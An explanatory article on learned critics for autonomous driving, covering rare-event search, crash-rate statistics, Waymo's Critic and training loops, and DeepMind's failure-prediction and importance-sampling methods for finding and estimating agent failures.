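# Learned critics for self-driving cars: finding rare driving events and judging good and bad driving

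## Why rare driving situations are hard to find and to judge

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that scores driving. It takes a few seconds of real or simulated traffic and gives a number or a verdict on how dangerous or difficult the moment was, or how well the car handled it. Companies that build self-driving cars want such models because their fleets produce far more driving than people could watch. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, covers millions of road miles a week, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and also has tens of billions of simulated miles to examine.

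The ego vehicle is the car whose driving a developer controls or judges. Its planner is the software that decides where the car goes next. The planner outputs a trajectory, which gives the car's planned position at each moment over the next few seconds. A driving log is a recording of a real drive, including the sensor data, the positions and the car's actions.

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that no other road user was moving in about half of a random sample of Waymo's recordings. Another quarter had moving traffic, though not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

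### What the long tail contains

In self-driving research, the long tail means the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together make up much of the risk. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, includes a flock of birds, a falling scooter and furniture on the road. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) adds an airplane on the road and passengers spilling out of a bus. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a burning vehicle ahead, where a sensible driver would turn around even if the lanes past it were clear.

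In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) complain that people use the phrase "long tail" without a formal definition, and they doubt that the shape of the frequency curve matters much. They argue that the difficulty comes from how rare dangerous moments are and from the huge number of variables (weather, road layout, the habits of other road users) that combine to produce them.

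People also use the phrase for three different things: rare objects, rare situations and rare failures. A rare object is something the car has seldom or never encountered, like the airplane. A rare situation is an unusual arrangement or sequence of events, though everything in it may be ordinary, such as a normal car driving the wrong way. A rare failure is a mistake specific to one planner, in a situation another planner would handle. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes what a scene contains, how events unfold over time, and cases where a model reaches its own limits.

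An odd object, such as a sofa on the pavement, often has no effect on what the car does. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from the logs of the developer Motional and included a clip only if the unusual element made the car change its behaviour, by braking, yielding, stopping or changing lanes. Familiar objects can also be deadly. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out that a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car is a known risk, which is hard to handle because there is little time to react. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that many rare cases are not difficult, even for a model that never encountered them in development.

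Rare failures are the hardest of these to define, because they depend on what the model has learned. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input that has a probability of about zero under the training data, so it stops being a corner case once developers add it to that data. They note that an earlier taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that operate only in traffic jams. A catalogue of one planner's failures can therefore become outdated when the developer retrains the planner, and a critic that learned from last year's failures may flag problems that this year's planner no longer has.

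### Why counting crashes is slow

The obvious way to find out whether a car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Suppose the car has a fixed chance $p$ of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run of $n$ miles, the question is how large $p$ could be before such a run becomes implausible, and statisticians usually draw that line at 5%:

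$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For very small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If an event never occurs in $n$ miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$ per mile.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to human driving in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $p$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $3/p$ is about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do so.

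That case assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

Milder events happen more often, so fewer miles are needed. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires about 4 million miles without an injury, and at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it requires about 1.6 million without a crash. But test cars are unlikely to drive that far without a crash. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had 11 crashes in roughly 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

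Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, which is still short of 275 million. Even if no one had died in any of those miles, the upper bound would be about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human figure. The comparison is also rough, because RAND's benchmark covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while a taxi fleet drives in chosen cities. The formula also assumes that the driver doesn't change, but developers keep revising their software, so miles driven under an old version are only partial evidence about a new one.

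Rare failures are hard to find in other learned systems too. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, state that a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ trials to be confident that a learned system's failure rate is below $\epsilon$. With fewer, random testing can miss the failures entirely and make the system seem safer than it is.

### Why ordinary training neglects rare failures

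Rarity hinders learning as well as measurement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the simplest version of the argument. They write for Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, and their essay presents the company's own tool, Meteor, as the solution. That deserves some skepticism, but the argument does not depend on the tool.

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a measure of error that the procedure averages over all the examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask the reader to picture a motorcycle rider who has fallen and lies in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Call the probability of this scene $p$, and scale the loss so that total failure costs 1. The average is then

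$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,L_{\text{rider}}$

If the car gets the scene wrong every time, $L_{\text{rider}}$ is 1 and the scene adds only $p$ to the average loss. For example, if $p$ is one in a million, fixing the error completely lowers the average loss by about a millionth. If the loss on ordinary driving is 0.01, reducing that loss by one part in ten thousand lowers the average by the same amount. Training rewards both improvements equally, even though only the first saves the rider.

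The argument depends on that ceiling of 1. A developer could multiply the loss on fallen riders by a million, and the scene would then count in full. But someone must first know that the scene exists and find examples of it, and finding them is a critic's job. Mobileye proposes a similar approach, called Meteor. It identifies a kind of scene in which the model fails, gathers or generates variations of it, and checks that the failure recurs across them. Training then focuses on the worst such kind of scene instead of the average example. The essay reports no measurement of how much this improves driving.

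The paper claims, with less support, that lowering the loss from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ through scale alone would take $10^{40}$ times more data and parameters. This follows from its formula, in which loss falls as the 0.1 power of scale, but only if the exponent stays constant over four orders of magnitude of loss.

Liu and Feng reach a similar conclusion by analyzing noise in training. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of examples are safety-critical and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Setting the contributions of the rest to zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Liu and Feng prove that keeping them makes the variance of the estimate at least $1/\rho$ times larger, which is a factor of at least a million if one example in a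 million is critical. The proof assumes that the size of the individual gradients is unrelated to whether an example is critical, which they consider plausible mainly at the start of training. They add that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, while the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

### Search and judgement

A critic can search for the moments that deserve attention, and it can judge whether the driving was good. Waymo's production Critic does both, and the two jobs are easy to confuse.

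A driving event can be rare even when the car drives well. When Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator, it showed a simulation, starting from a real event, in which one of its cars evades a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction. A search critic should rank that clip near the top. If the car braked and steered as a good driver would, a judgement critic should score its driving well. A developer who uses the search score to measure driving quality will penalise the planner for meeting a wrong-way driver. Keeping only clips of bad driving would also be a mistake, because it would discard this useful example. In the 2022 preprint of their article, Liu and Feng argue that training needs near misses, in which the car successfully avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because a model has to learn from both rewards and penalties.

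Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the critic flags. When real events are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make precision very low. If 300 clips in a million matter, and a critic flags 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it finds 297 real events but also raises almost 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 3%. Raising the threshold for a flag removes false alarms, but the critic then usually misses more of the 300 real events.

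Recall is harder to measure because someone has to know what the critic missed. Huang and colleagues had a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and answers in text) rate the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, then sent clips rated 5 or above to human experts. The experts confirmed about 82% of these as valid long-tail scenarios. That precision is respectable, though it helped that Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs. Recall is unknown because the experts did not review the clips rated below 5.

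Rare situations are also hard to judge because good driving is hard to define. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this was correct depends on how much danger it created for people nearby and whether the rules make any exception. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise scoring formulas that heavily penalise leaving the road, since a car might reasonably put two wheels on the verge in an emergency.

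### Testing a planner, and checking a critic

An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with a recording, in which other road users cannot react to the car. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulation and its actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, for example, the simulated driver behind it brakes too. Open-loop tests need few resources and use real scenes. Closed-loop tests can show the consequences of a decision, but only as accurately as the simulator reproduces human behavior. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

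The common open-loop score is average displacement error, or ADE: the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. If $x_t$ is the planned position at moment $t$ and $y_t$ the recorded one, then over $T$ moments

$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - y_t \rVert$

Xu and colleagues object to average displacement error (ADE) because it compares a plan with one recorded future when several would have been reasonable. For example, if the recorded driver passed to the left of a sofa in the road, a plan that passes it on the right with just as much room may have an error of two or three metres. A plan that stays within 30 centimetres of the recording but clips the sofa scores far better.

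A critic is itself a model and can be wrong, so its scores also need checking. They can be checked against four things.

1. Human judgement. People watch the clip and grade it. They can do this for any scene, including ones that no formula covers, but a grade for a manoeuvre that the car never made remains an opinion. Huang and colleagues are careful to describe their labels for such alternatives as assessments of risk, not observed outcomes.
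2. Simulated outcomes. A developer runs the planner through the moment in simulation and counts what goes wrong. Bronstein and colleagues count only collisions and near misses attributable to the planner, which leaves out those that other road users cause. The check inherits every flaw of the simulator.
3. Near misses. These are events that came close to a collision by some stated measure of distance or time. A frequent choice is time-to-collision, roughly the time left before two road users would meet if neither changed course or speed. Near misses are more plentiful than crashes, but the count depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and time-to-collision is awkward to compute for something as shapeless as a flock of birds.
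4. Real crashes. These are the harm that the other checks stand in for, and the $3/n$ rule applies to them with full force. A critic whose high scores regularly preceded actual crashes would have the best support of all, yet the safer a fleet becomes, the fewer crashes it supplies to test the critic on.

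## Waymo's Critic and the loop that retrains its cars

Waymo described its production Critic in blog posts in December 2025 and August 2026. The Critic is one of three systems Waymo builds from the same large model. The Driver controls the cars, the Simulator generates traffic for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic examines the resulting driving. In March 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint that the Critic has to "find interesting events" and then judge which behaviour was good and which was bad.

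Dolgov also explained why a driverless service needs such a system. A developer can fine-tune an ordinary vision-language model (train it further on a narrower task) to produce trajectories instead of text, as Waymo did in a research project called EMMA. Dolgov says that such a model drives well in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what driverless operation requires. He adds that a company selling only driver assistance could perhaps stop there and do without the Simulator and the Critic. Waymo needs them for the failures that remain once ordinary driving works.

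### From one foundation model to three systems

The shared model is the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo described it in December 2025 as having two encoders, which convert raw data into a form the rest of the model can use. The first combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and works fast enough for quick reactions. The second, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, is slower and handles scenes where the meaning matters more than the geometry, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, generates trajectories for the car and supplies signals for checking those trajectories. *ML at Waymo*, a set of conference slides (Tsui, 2026), also lists written rationales among the vision-language model's outputs.

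Waymo adapts this model into three teacher models, one to drive, one to simulate and one to critique driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo uses each one to train a smaller student model, a process called distillation. The teacher Critic analyses driving and labels it, the student Critic learns to reproduce those labels, and the student then evaluates the driving logs.

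In a simple version of distillation, if $T(x)$ is the teacher's score for a clip $x$ and $S(x)$ is the student's, training minimises the average gap over $N$ clips:

$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(S(x_i) - T(x_i)\bigr)^2$

Waymo has not published its distillation formula, but with almost any version, a student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes, and a rare kind of event on which the two disagree adds as little to the average as the fallen motorcyclist did. Waymo writes that distillation retains the performance of the large models. Good average agreement would be weak evidence of that for a critic meant to find rare events.

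Waymo accepts the smaller model because it has so much driving to review. In March 2026, Dolgov said the fleet had about 3,000 cars and drove over 4 million driverless miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving, which would take 5,000 people working 40 hours a week to watch. The tens of billions of simulated miles would add to that. If the Critic wrongly flagged one mile in a thousand, it would produce 4,000 false alarms a week from road driving alone.

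In August Waymo wrote that it tunes the Critic to catch breaches of safety and traffic law, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Jerky stops are common and passengers can report them, but a dangerous misjudgement may occur once in millions of miles and be recorded only in the log. An overall accuracy figure would mostly reflect how well a critic catches jerky stops, so it could be high even if the critic is poor at catching dangerous misjudgements.

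### Outputs that ordinary software can check

The parts of a neural network usually pass information to each other as embeddings, long lists of numbers whose individual entries have no fixed meaning. Waymo's model does this too, so that training can adjust all its parts together. But it also produces a structured description of the objects in the scene, their attributes, and the layout of roads and lanes.

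If this description puts a cyclist 1.2 metres to the left of the car's path, on a road with a limit of 25 miles per hour, a short program can calculate the gap as the car passes, the closing speed and whether the car broke the limit. An engineer can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, which nobody can do with an embedding. Waymo uses these checkable signals in the Critic's evaluations and as feedback for training. Dolgov adds that a system that goes only from pixels to trajectories has to simulate every pixel, which is very inefficient, while a system with structured descriptions can run many of its simulations on the objects alone.

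But the calculation can be wrong if the description is wrong. If the encoder misses a cyclist, the program can't detect that the car passed too close to one. Much of what people mean by good driving also has no formula. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced an explicit, modular system with one trained as a whole, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said one reason was that "codifying human values was really difficult". Dolgov considers objects, signs and speed limits correct but not sufficient, so Waymo's model keeps its embeddings alongside them.

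### The inner loop: practice in simulation

Waymo trains the Driver in two loops. The inner loop runs in simulation, without a real car, so the Driver can crash as often as training requires. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The Simulator sets up a scene, the Driver chooses an action, the Simulator works out how the surrounding traffic responds, and the Driver chooses again. The Critic gives rewards and penalties for the resulting driving, and training makes the Driver more likely to repeat the rewarded choices in similar situations.

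Dolgov says that imitation, which means training the Driver to copy recorded human driving, was not enough for the long tail of rare events. One reason is that good drivers rarely get into bad positions, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one. In a closed-loop simulation, the Driver gets into bad positions through its own actions and has to find a way out.

The word "critic" has an older and narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $\gamma$ be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total from now on is

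$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

and a textbook critic estimates the average total that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid s, a\,]$

In Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), the interviewer notes that this function appeared in Dolgov's thesis and, years later, in Waymo's papers. The function forecasts rewards that are already defined, so if they don't account for cyclists' discomfort, even a perfect forecast won't either.

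Waymo's Critic has a bigger role, because Dolgov describes it as the source of the opinion behind the reward function. An error in the reward changes what the training aims at, whereas an error in a forecast makes training slower or less stable. The Critic must also weigh comfort against clearance, since the Driver can often make the ride smoother by leaving a slightly smaller gap. Dolgov says safety comes first, followed by a smooth and predictable ride for passengers and everyone around the car. Waymo has not published the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how much clearance the reward function lets the Driver give up for a smoother ride.

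### Rare events from a generative simulator

Practice helps only with situations the Simulator can produce. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates its most realistic simulated environments. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data along with camera images. The demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

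Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can describe a change, such as snow or dusk, in words. They can place other road users and alter the road layout or the traffic lights. They can also make the car drive differently from how it drove in the recording, which matters most for a critic. If the real car yielded, the model can show what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Older methods reconstruct a scene from the car's recorded images, and the picture breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The World Model generates the missing views.

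Waymo's announcement shows demonstrations but does not measure how closely simulated events match real ones, and it is hard to see what a simulated tornado could be measured against. Waymo has advertised for an engineer to separate true driving challenges from simulation artefacts, including logic gaps, physics glitches and model hallucinations, so it clearly knows about the problem. When the Critic flags a simulated crash, the Driver may have driven badly, or the simulator may have made a lorry appear out of nowhere. Training on the second kind of crash would teach the Driver to react to dangers that do not occur on real roads.

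### The outer loop: from a flagged drive to new software

The outer loop starts with real driving. Waymo now has far more driverless miles than miles with a person at the wheel, so the Driver mostly learns from recordings of its own driving, including its mistakes.

In an invented example, a man stands on a ladder leaning against a streetlight, with the ladder's feet at the edge of the road. A Waymo car passes half a metre from the ladder at 25 miles per hour. It hits nothing, stays in its lane and keeps to the speed limit, and the passenger is looking at a phone. Most careful drivers would have slowed down and moved over.

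That night, the student Critic processes all the fleet's logs from the day and flags the pass as poor driving. Passengers and local people can also report events to Waymo, but nobody has complained about this one. Automatic labelling software then sorts the clip into a category, perhaps one for people working at the roadside.

Next, Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data for the Driver. In one, the car slows to 12 miles per hour and moves a metre to the left. In another, with a van coming the other way, it waits behind the ladder until the van has gone. Waymo has not explained how it produces these alternatives or who decides that they are better. This may be the most consequential gap in its account, because flags only mark problems and the Driver learns what to do instead from the alternatives.

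After the new Driver is trained, the Simulator runs it through the original scene and, ideally, through many variations, such as the ladder standing on the other side, rain falling, or a car following closely. The Critic scores these runs to verify the fix. A useful test would also include ladders that need no response, such as one strapped to the roof of a parked van, because otherwise the Driver could pass by slowing down for every ladder.

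A software update that scores well must still pass a safety review before Waymo deploys it. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's twelve acceptance criteria and the governance structure for applying them. Waymo uses these for safety-relevant software updates, and also before it enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. If the update passes, the fleet receives it, the cars encounter more rare events, and the Critic analyzes those logs too.

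### What Waymo has not published

Neither post reports the Critic's precision or recall, how often it agrees with human raters, how much accuracy the student loses compared with the teacher, or how often the Critic approves a fix that turns out not to work. Neither compares a Driver trained with the Critic to one trained without it. The whole arrangement may well have improved Waymo's cars, as the company says, but better sensors, larger models and more data arrived over the same years, and Waymo hasn't published enough to separate their effects.

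Later talks have not filled the gap. In a March 2026 interview, Dolgov explained what the Critic is for but gave no error rates for it. Tsui, who leads Waymo's machine-learning platform, names finding the most valuable training data as a key challenge, which is close to the Critic's search job, but reports no results. In August, Waymo made the stronger claim that the Critic, together with "calibrated driving data", lets it measure the Driver's quality precisely in any scenario. It gave no further evidence and did not explain what the calibration consists of. The measurement is hard to call precise without a published error, and "any scenario" includes scenarios that are new to the Critic.

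Waymo could produce these numbers without much difficulty. To measure precision, human raters could grade a sample of the clips the Critic flagged. To measure recall, they could grade a random sample of the clips it did not flag, though that sample would have to be large because serious failures are rare. Waymo could also measure recall by planting simulated failures among ordinary logs and counting how many the Critic finds. The company may already do all of this internally. It has published test results for an earlier model that scored how difficult recorded scenes were, so it does not withhold all figures of this kind.

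Waymo also has a commercial reason to describe its system favourably. Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president who wrote the August post, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that he wanted to counter the idea that AI is a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios observed that the standards he recommends favour Waymo, the company with the longest history of testing.

### Does the Critic stop the Driver "grading its own homework"?

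Waymo argues in the August post that without a robust Critic the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". The argument has some merit, because a planner already has to rank possible trajectories to choose one. If Waymo used the same preferences to assess the drive afterwards, nearly everything the Driver did would be rated as good. Waymo trains the Critic for a different task, and the Critic doesn't have to run in real time. The log also includes the seconds after each decision, so a gap that looked safe when the car pulled out may look much worse if another driver then brakes hard.

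But the Driver and the Critic come from one foundation model. Dolgov says the Critic draws on a "similar fundamental understanding" to the one the Driver needs, and he presents this as an advantage because improving the shared model improves all three systems. Errors in the shared model also spread to all three. If it represents the man on the ladder as part of the streetlight, the Driver will pass close to him, and the Critic will find no fault because it will also treat him as part of the streetlight.

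Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the Driver's mistakes begin with a misreading of the scene, and half are bad choices in a scene that it read correctly. The Critic misses only 5% of the bad choices, but it misses 90% of the misreadings because it makes them too. Overall it misses

$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.475$

or nearly half of the mistakes. If Waymo then fixed everything that the Critic flagged, misreadings would make up about 95% of the mistakes that remained. The number of flags would drop to zero, and anyone who followed the Critic's reports would conclude that the Driver had become perfect. The real proportions could be far better than these, but Waymo has published nothing that would show it.

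The Critic's other roles make the problem worse. It rewards the Driver in the inner loop, finds the Driver's faults in the outer loop and then verifies the repairs. Training pushes the Driver towards whatever the Critic scores highly, even when the score is wrong, and a later check by the same Critic will repeat the mistake. The teacher Critic also builds evaluation datasets automatically. If Waymo tested the student Critic only on those, it would learn how closely the student matches the teacher, but not whether the teacher is right. Thirumalai told Axios that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He was arguing against rivals who rely on a single end-to-end system, but a Critic made from a large model has the same weakness.

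Waymo could use simulation to answer this objection better than it has so far. When the Simulator generates camera and lidar data from a structured scene, the scene already records what is there and where. If an engineer places a man on a ladder at a certain spot, software can calculate his distance from the car without needing a model to recognise him. Waymo could use such scenes to find which misreadings the Driver and the Critic share. Genie 3 also adds knowledge from videos that Waymo's fleet never recorded. However, this method can only test situations that a person or program has thought to include.

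Waymo's cars carry a validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that violates them or risks a collision. It can block a bad plan even if the Critic rated similar plans highly in training. It is unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo called it independent in August, but in December the company listed signals for trajectory validation among the outputs of the foundation model's decoder. If the layer gets its object data from that decoder, it shares the Driver's perception errors. It would also allow the ladder manoeuvre, which broke no law and hit nobody.

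Human engineers can check the model because they do not share its errors, and Waymo says the Critic frees them to concentrate on the most complex cases. But if the Critic picks those cases, the engineers never see the events it missed. People also make mistakes. Dolgov recalls a log in which a car slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. He first suspected noise, because no sensor should have been able to detect anyone through the bus, but lidar pulses had passed underneath it and detected the person's moving feet. A reviewer with only the camera images might have marked the car's correct decision to slow down as needless braking.

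Waymo has also built ReD, a model driver meant to help its cars avoid accidents (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). ReD represents a careful human, and Waymo compares its reactions with those of the cars (Servan, 2026, *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes*). The comparison can show, without relying on the Critic, that a car braked half a second later than a careful person would have. It suits sudden hazards, such as a car pulling out, but is less useful for the ladder, where the question is whether the car recognised a hazard in the first place.

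The remaining evidence comes from the road. Waymo learns of crashes and receives passenger complaints and police reports whether or not its Critic noticed anything, and the company acknowledges that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations may smooth over. This evidence is the most independent, but it arrives late and mostly after something has gone visibly wrong. The man on the ladder would not appear in it. To find him, Waymo would need people to review a random sample of the drives its Critic had rated good, and it has not said whether it does this.

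## Learned search for failures in simulation: DeepMind's failure predictor and Michigan's adversarial traffic

Waymo has published almost no test results for its Critic. Simulation researchers have published far more for simpler systems that, unlike the Critic, only search for failures. They can restart a simulated car from any situation as often as they like, so they can count failures by brute force and then measure how much faster a learned model finds them.

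### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor for agents, meaning trained models that choose actions, such as the driver of a simulated car. The predictor takes the starting conditions $x$ of a run, for example the shape of the road, and estimates the probability that the agent will fail:

$g(x) = P(\text{failure} \mid x)$

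The answer is a probability because the agent and the simulator are both slightly random, so the same start can end in a crash on one run and not on the next.

Running the finished agent from many starts and recording which runs fail yields few examples for training a failure predictor, because a good agent rarely fails. In one of the experiments, a typical agent failed about once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 runs of training. Collecting enough of its failures to train a predictor would have taken far more runs than training the agent did.

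Uesato and colleagues used records from the agent's own training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Each record included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the procedure had added to the agent's actions. They threw away the earliest records, when the agent failed very often.

They use a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product, $a(x)\,b(\theta)$, where $a$ is the difficulty of the start and $b$ is the weakness of version $\theta$ of the agent. A version that fails a hundred times as often supplies a hundred times as many examples for learning $a$. The predictor may still get $b$ badly wrong for the final agent, but that multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of the starts doesn't change. The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. If the final agent has a new kind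 of failure, the old records contain no examples of it.

The search program draws 1,000 starts at random, scores them all, and runs the agent only from the highest-scoring one. It repeats this until the agent fails. Scoring a start takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

The driving experiment used TORCS, a car-racing game, with no other cars on the track. The starting conditions were track shapes, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other experiment, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing and failed if its head dropped below 70 centimetres. Each experiment tested five separately trained agents. For the median driving agent, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure and the guided search needed 5. For the median humanoid agent, random testing needed 110,000 runs and the guided search needed 33. The median reduction in runs was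 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

The savings in time are smaller because the predictor needs training first. Random search took 2.7 hours to find a driving failure. The guided search took about 6 minutes, including 5 to train the predictor, making it 27 times faster. By the same calculation, it was 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of replaying the starts that had caused failures during training. For the typical humanoid agent, this found a failure about ten times sooner than random testing. But one agent had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed from others. A developer who checks a repair by rerunning only the clip that exposed the fault could likewise miss failures in other situations.

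They then used the predictor to choose the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not show which of those was safest. Using the guided test, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Later versions were not always safer than earlier ones, so a software update that a company describes as an improvement may not be safer either.

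### Turning a biased search into an estimate of risk

A collection of failures does not show how often an agent fails. If a tester picks the 1,000 worst-looking scenes and the car crashes in 100 of them, the 10% crash rate mostly reflects how the tester picked the scenes. Importance sampling corrects for this selection.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in ordinary traffic, $P$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the tester draws it from the chosen mixture, $Q$. Let $f(X)$ be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $f$ over ordinary traffic is the crash rate. Then

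$E_P[f(X)] = E_Q\!\left[f(X)\,\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right]$

The formula holds because scene $x$ appears in the test with frequency $q(x)$, so multiplying by $p(x)/q(x)$ cancels the $q(x)$ and leaves $p(x)$. For example, if the tester makes a scene a hundred times too common, each crash in that scene counts as a hundredth of a crash.

Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is a sharp cut-in, in which another car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle crashes in 10% of cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 random scenes has a 90% chance of finding no crash at all. Another tester makes half of the 1,000 runs cut-ins. About 50 of those 500 end in a crash, which looks like a crash rate of 5%. But each crash counts as only $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is

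$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0001$

which is the true rate.

The formula is exact for any $Q$ that includes every kind of failure, so the tester can choose the $Q$ that needs the fewest runs. The noise in the estimate depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 g(x)/q(x)$ over all scenes, which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{g(x)}$. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw a scene from the ordinary distribution and run it with probability $\sqrt{g(x)}$. They run a scene with a 1% chance of failure a tenth as often as an equally common scene in which failure is certain, whereas without the square root they would run it a hundredth as often.

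But the tester needs to know roughly where the failures are before choosing $Q$. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists this as a limitation of importance sampling, which requires finding many failures before learning how they are distributed. Training on weaker agents can avoid this problem.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 runs and the guided method 750, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, they needed 510,000 and 15,000, a 34-fold reduction. The reductions for finding a single failure were much larger, 198-fold and 3,100-fold, because a search can stop at one failure, while an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. To know the true rates, the team ran 20 million random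 episodes of the humanoid and 5 million of driving, which nobody can do with real cars.

### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

If a load also falls off a lorry ahead in another 1 in 1,000 scenes of the cut-in example, and the car crashes in 20% of those scenes, its true overall crash rate is 3 in 10,000. The predictor's training data contained no falling loads, and the predictor scores these scenes as safe. The tester therefore draws them with a probability of only one in a million.

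In 999 out of 1,000 tests, none of the 1,000 runs will include a falling load. The tester gets the same 50 or so crashes as before and the same estimate of 1 in 10,000, so the results look perfectly consistent, even though the estimate is now a third of the true rate. In the remaining test, a falling load appears. If the car hits it, that one crash counts as $0.001/0.000001 = 1000$ crashes, and the estimated crash rate is slightly above 100%.

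The estimate is still unbiased, because a few extremely high results balance many low ones over repeated tests. But a developer who runs the test only once will probably get an estimate that is too low. If the predictor ruled out falling loads completely, even the average over many tests would be wrong.

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that the rarity of failures leads to dangerous underestimates of how often they happen, and that these underestimates are extremely hard to detect. They add that the best existing method with a guarantee of correctness gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and only under certain conditions.

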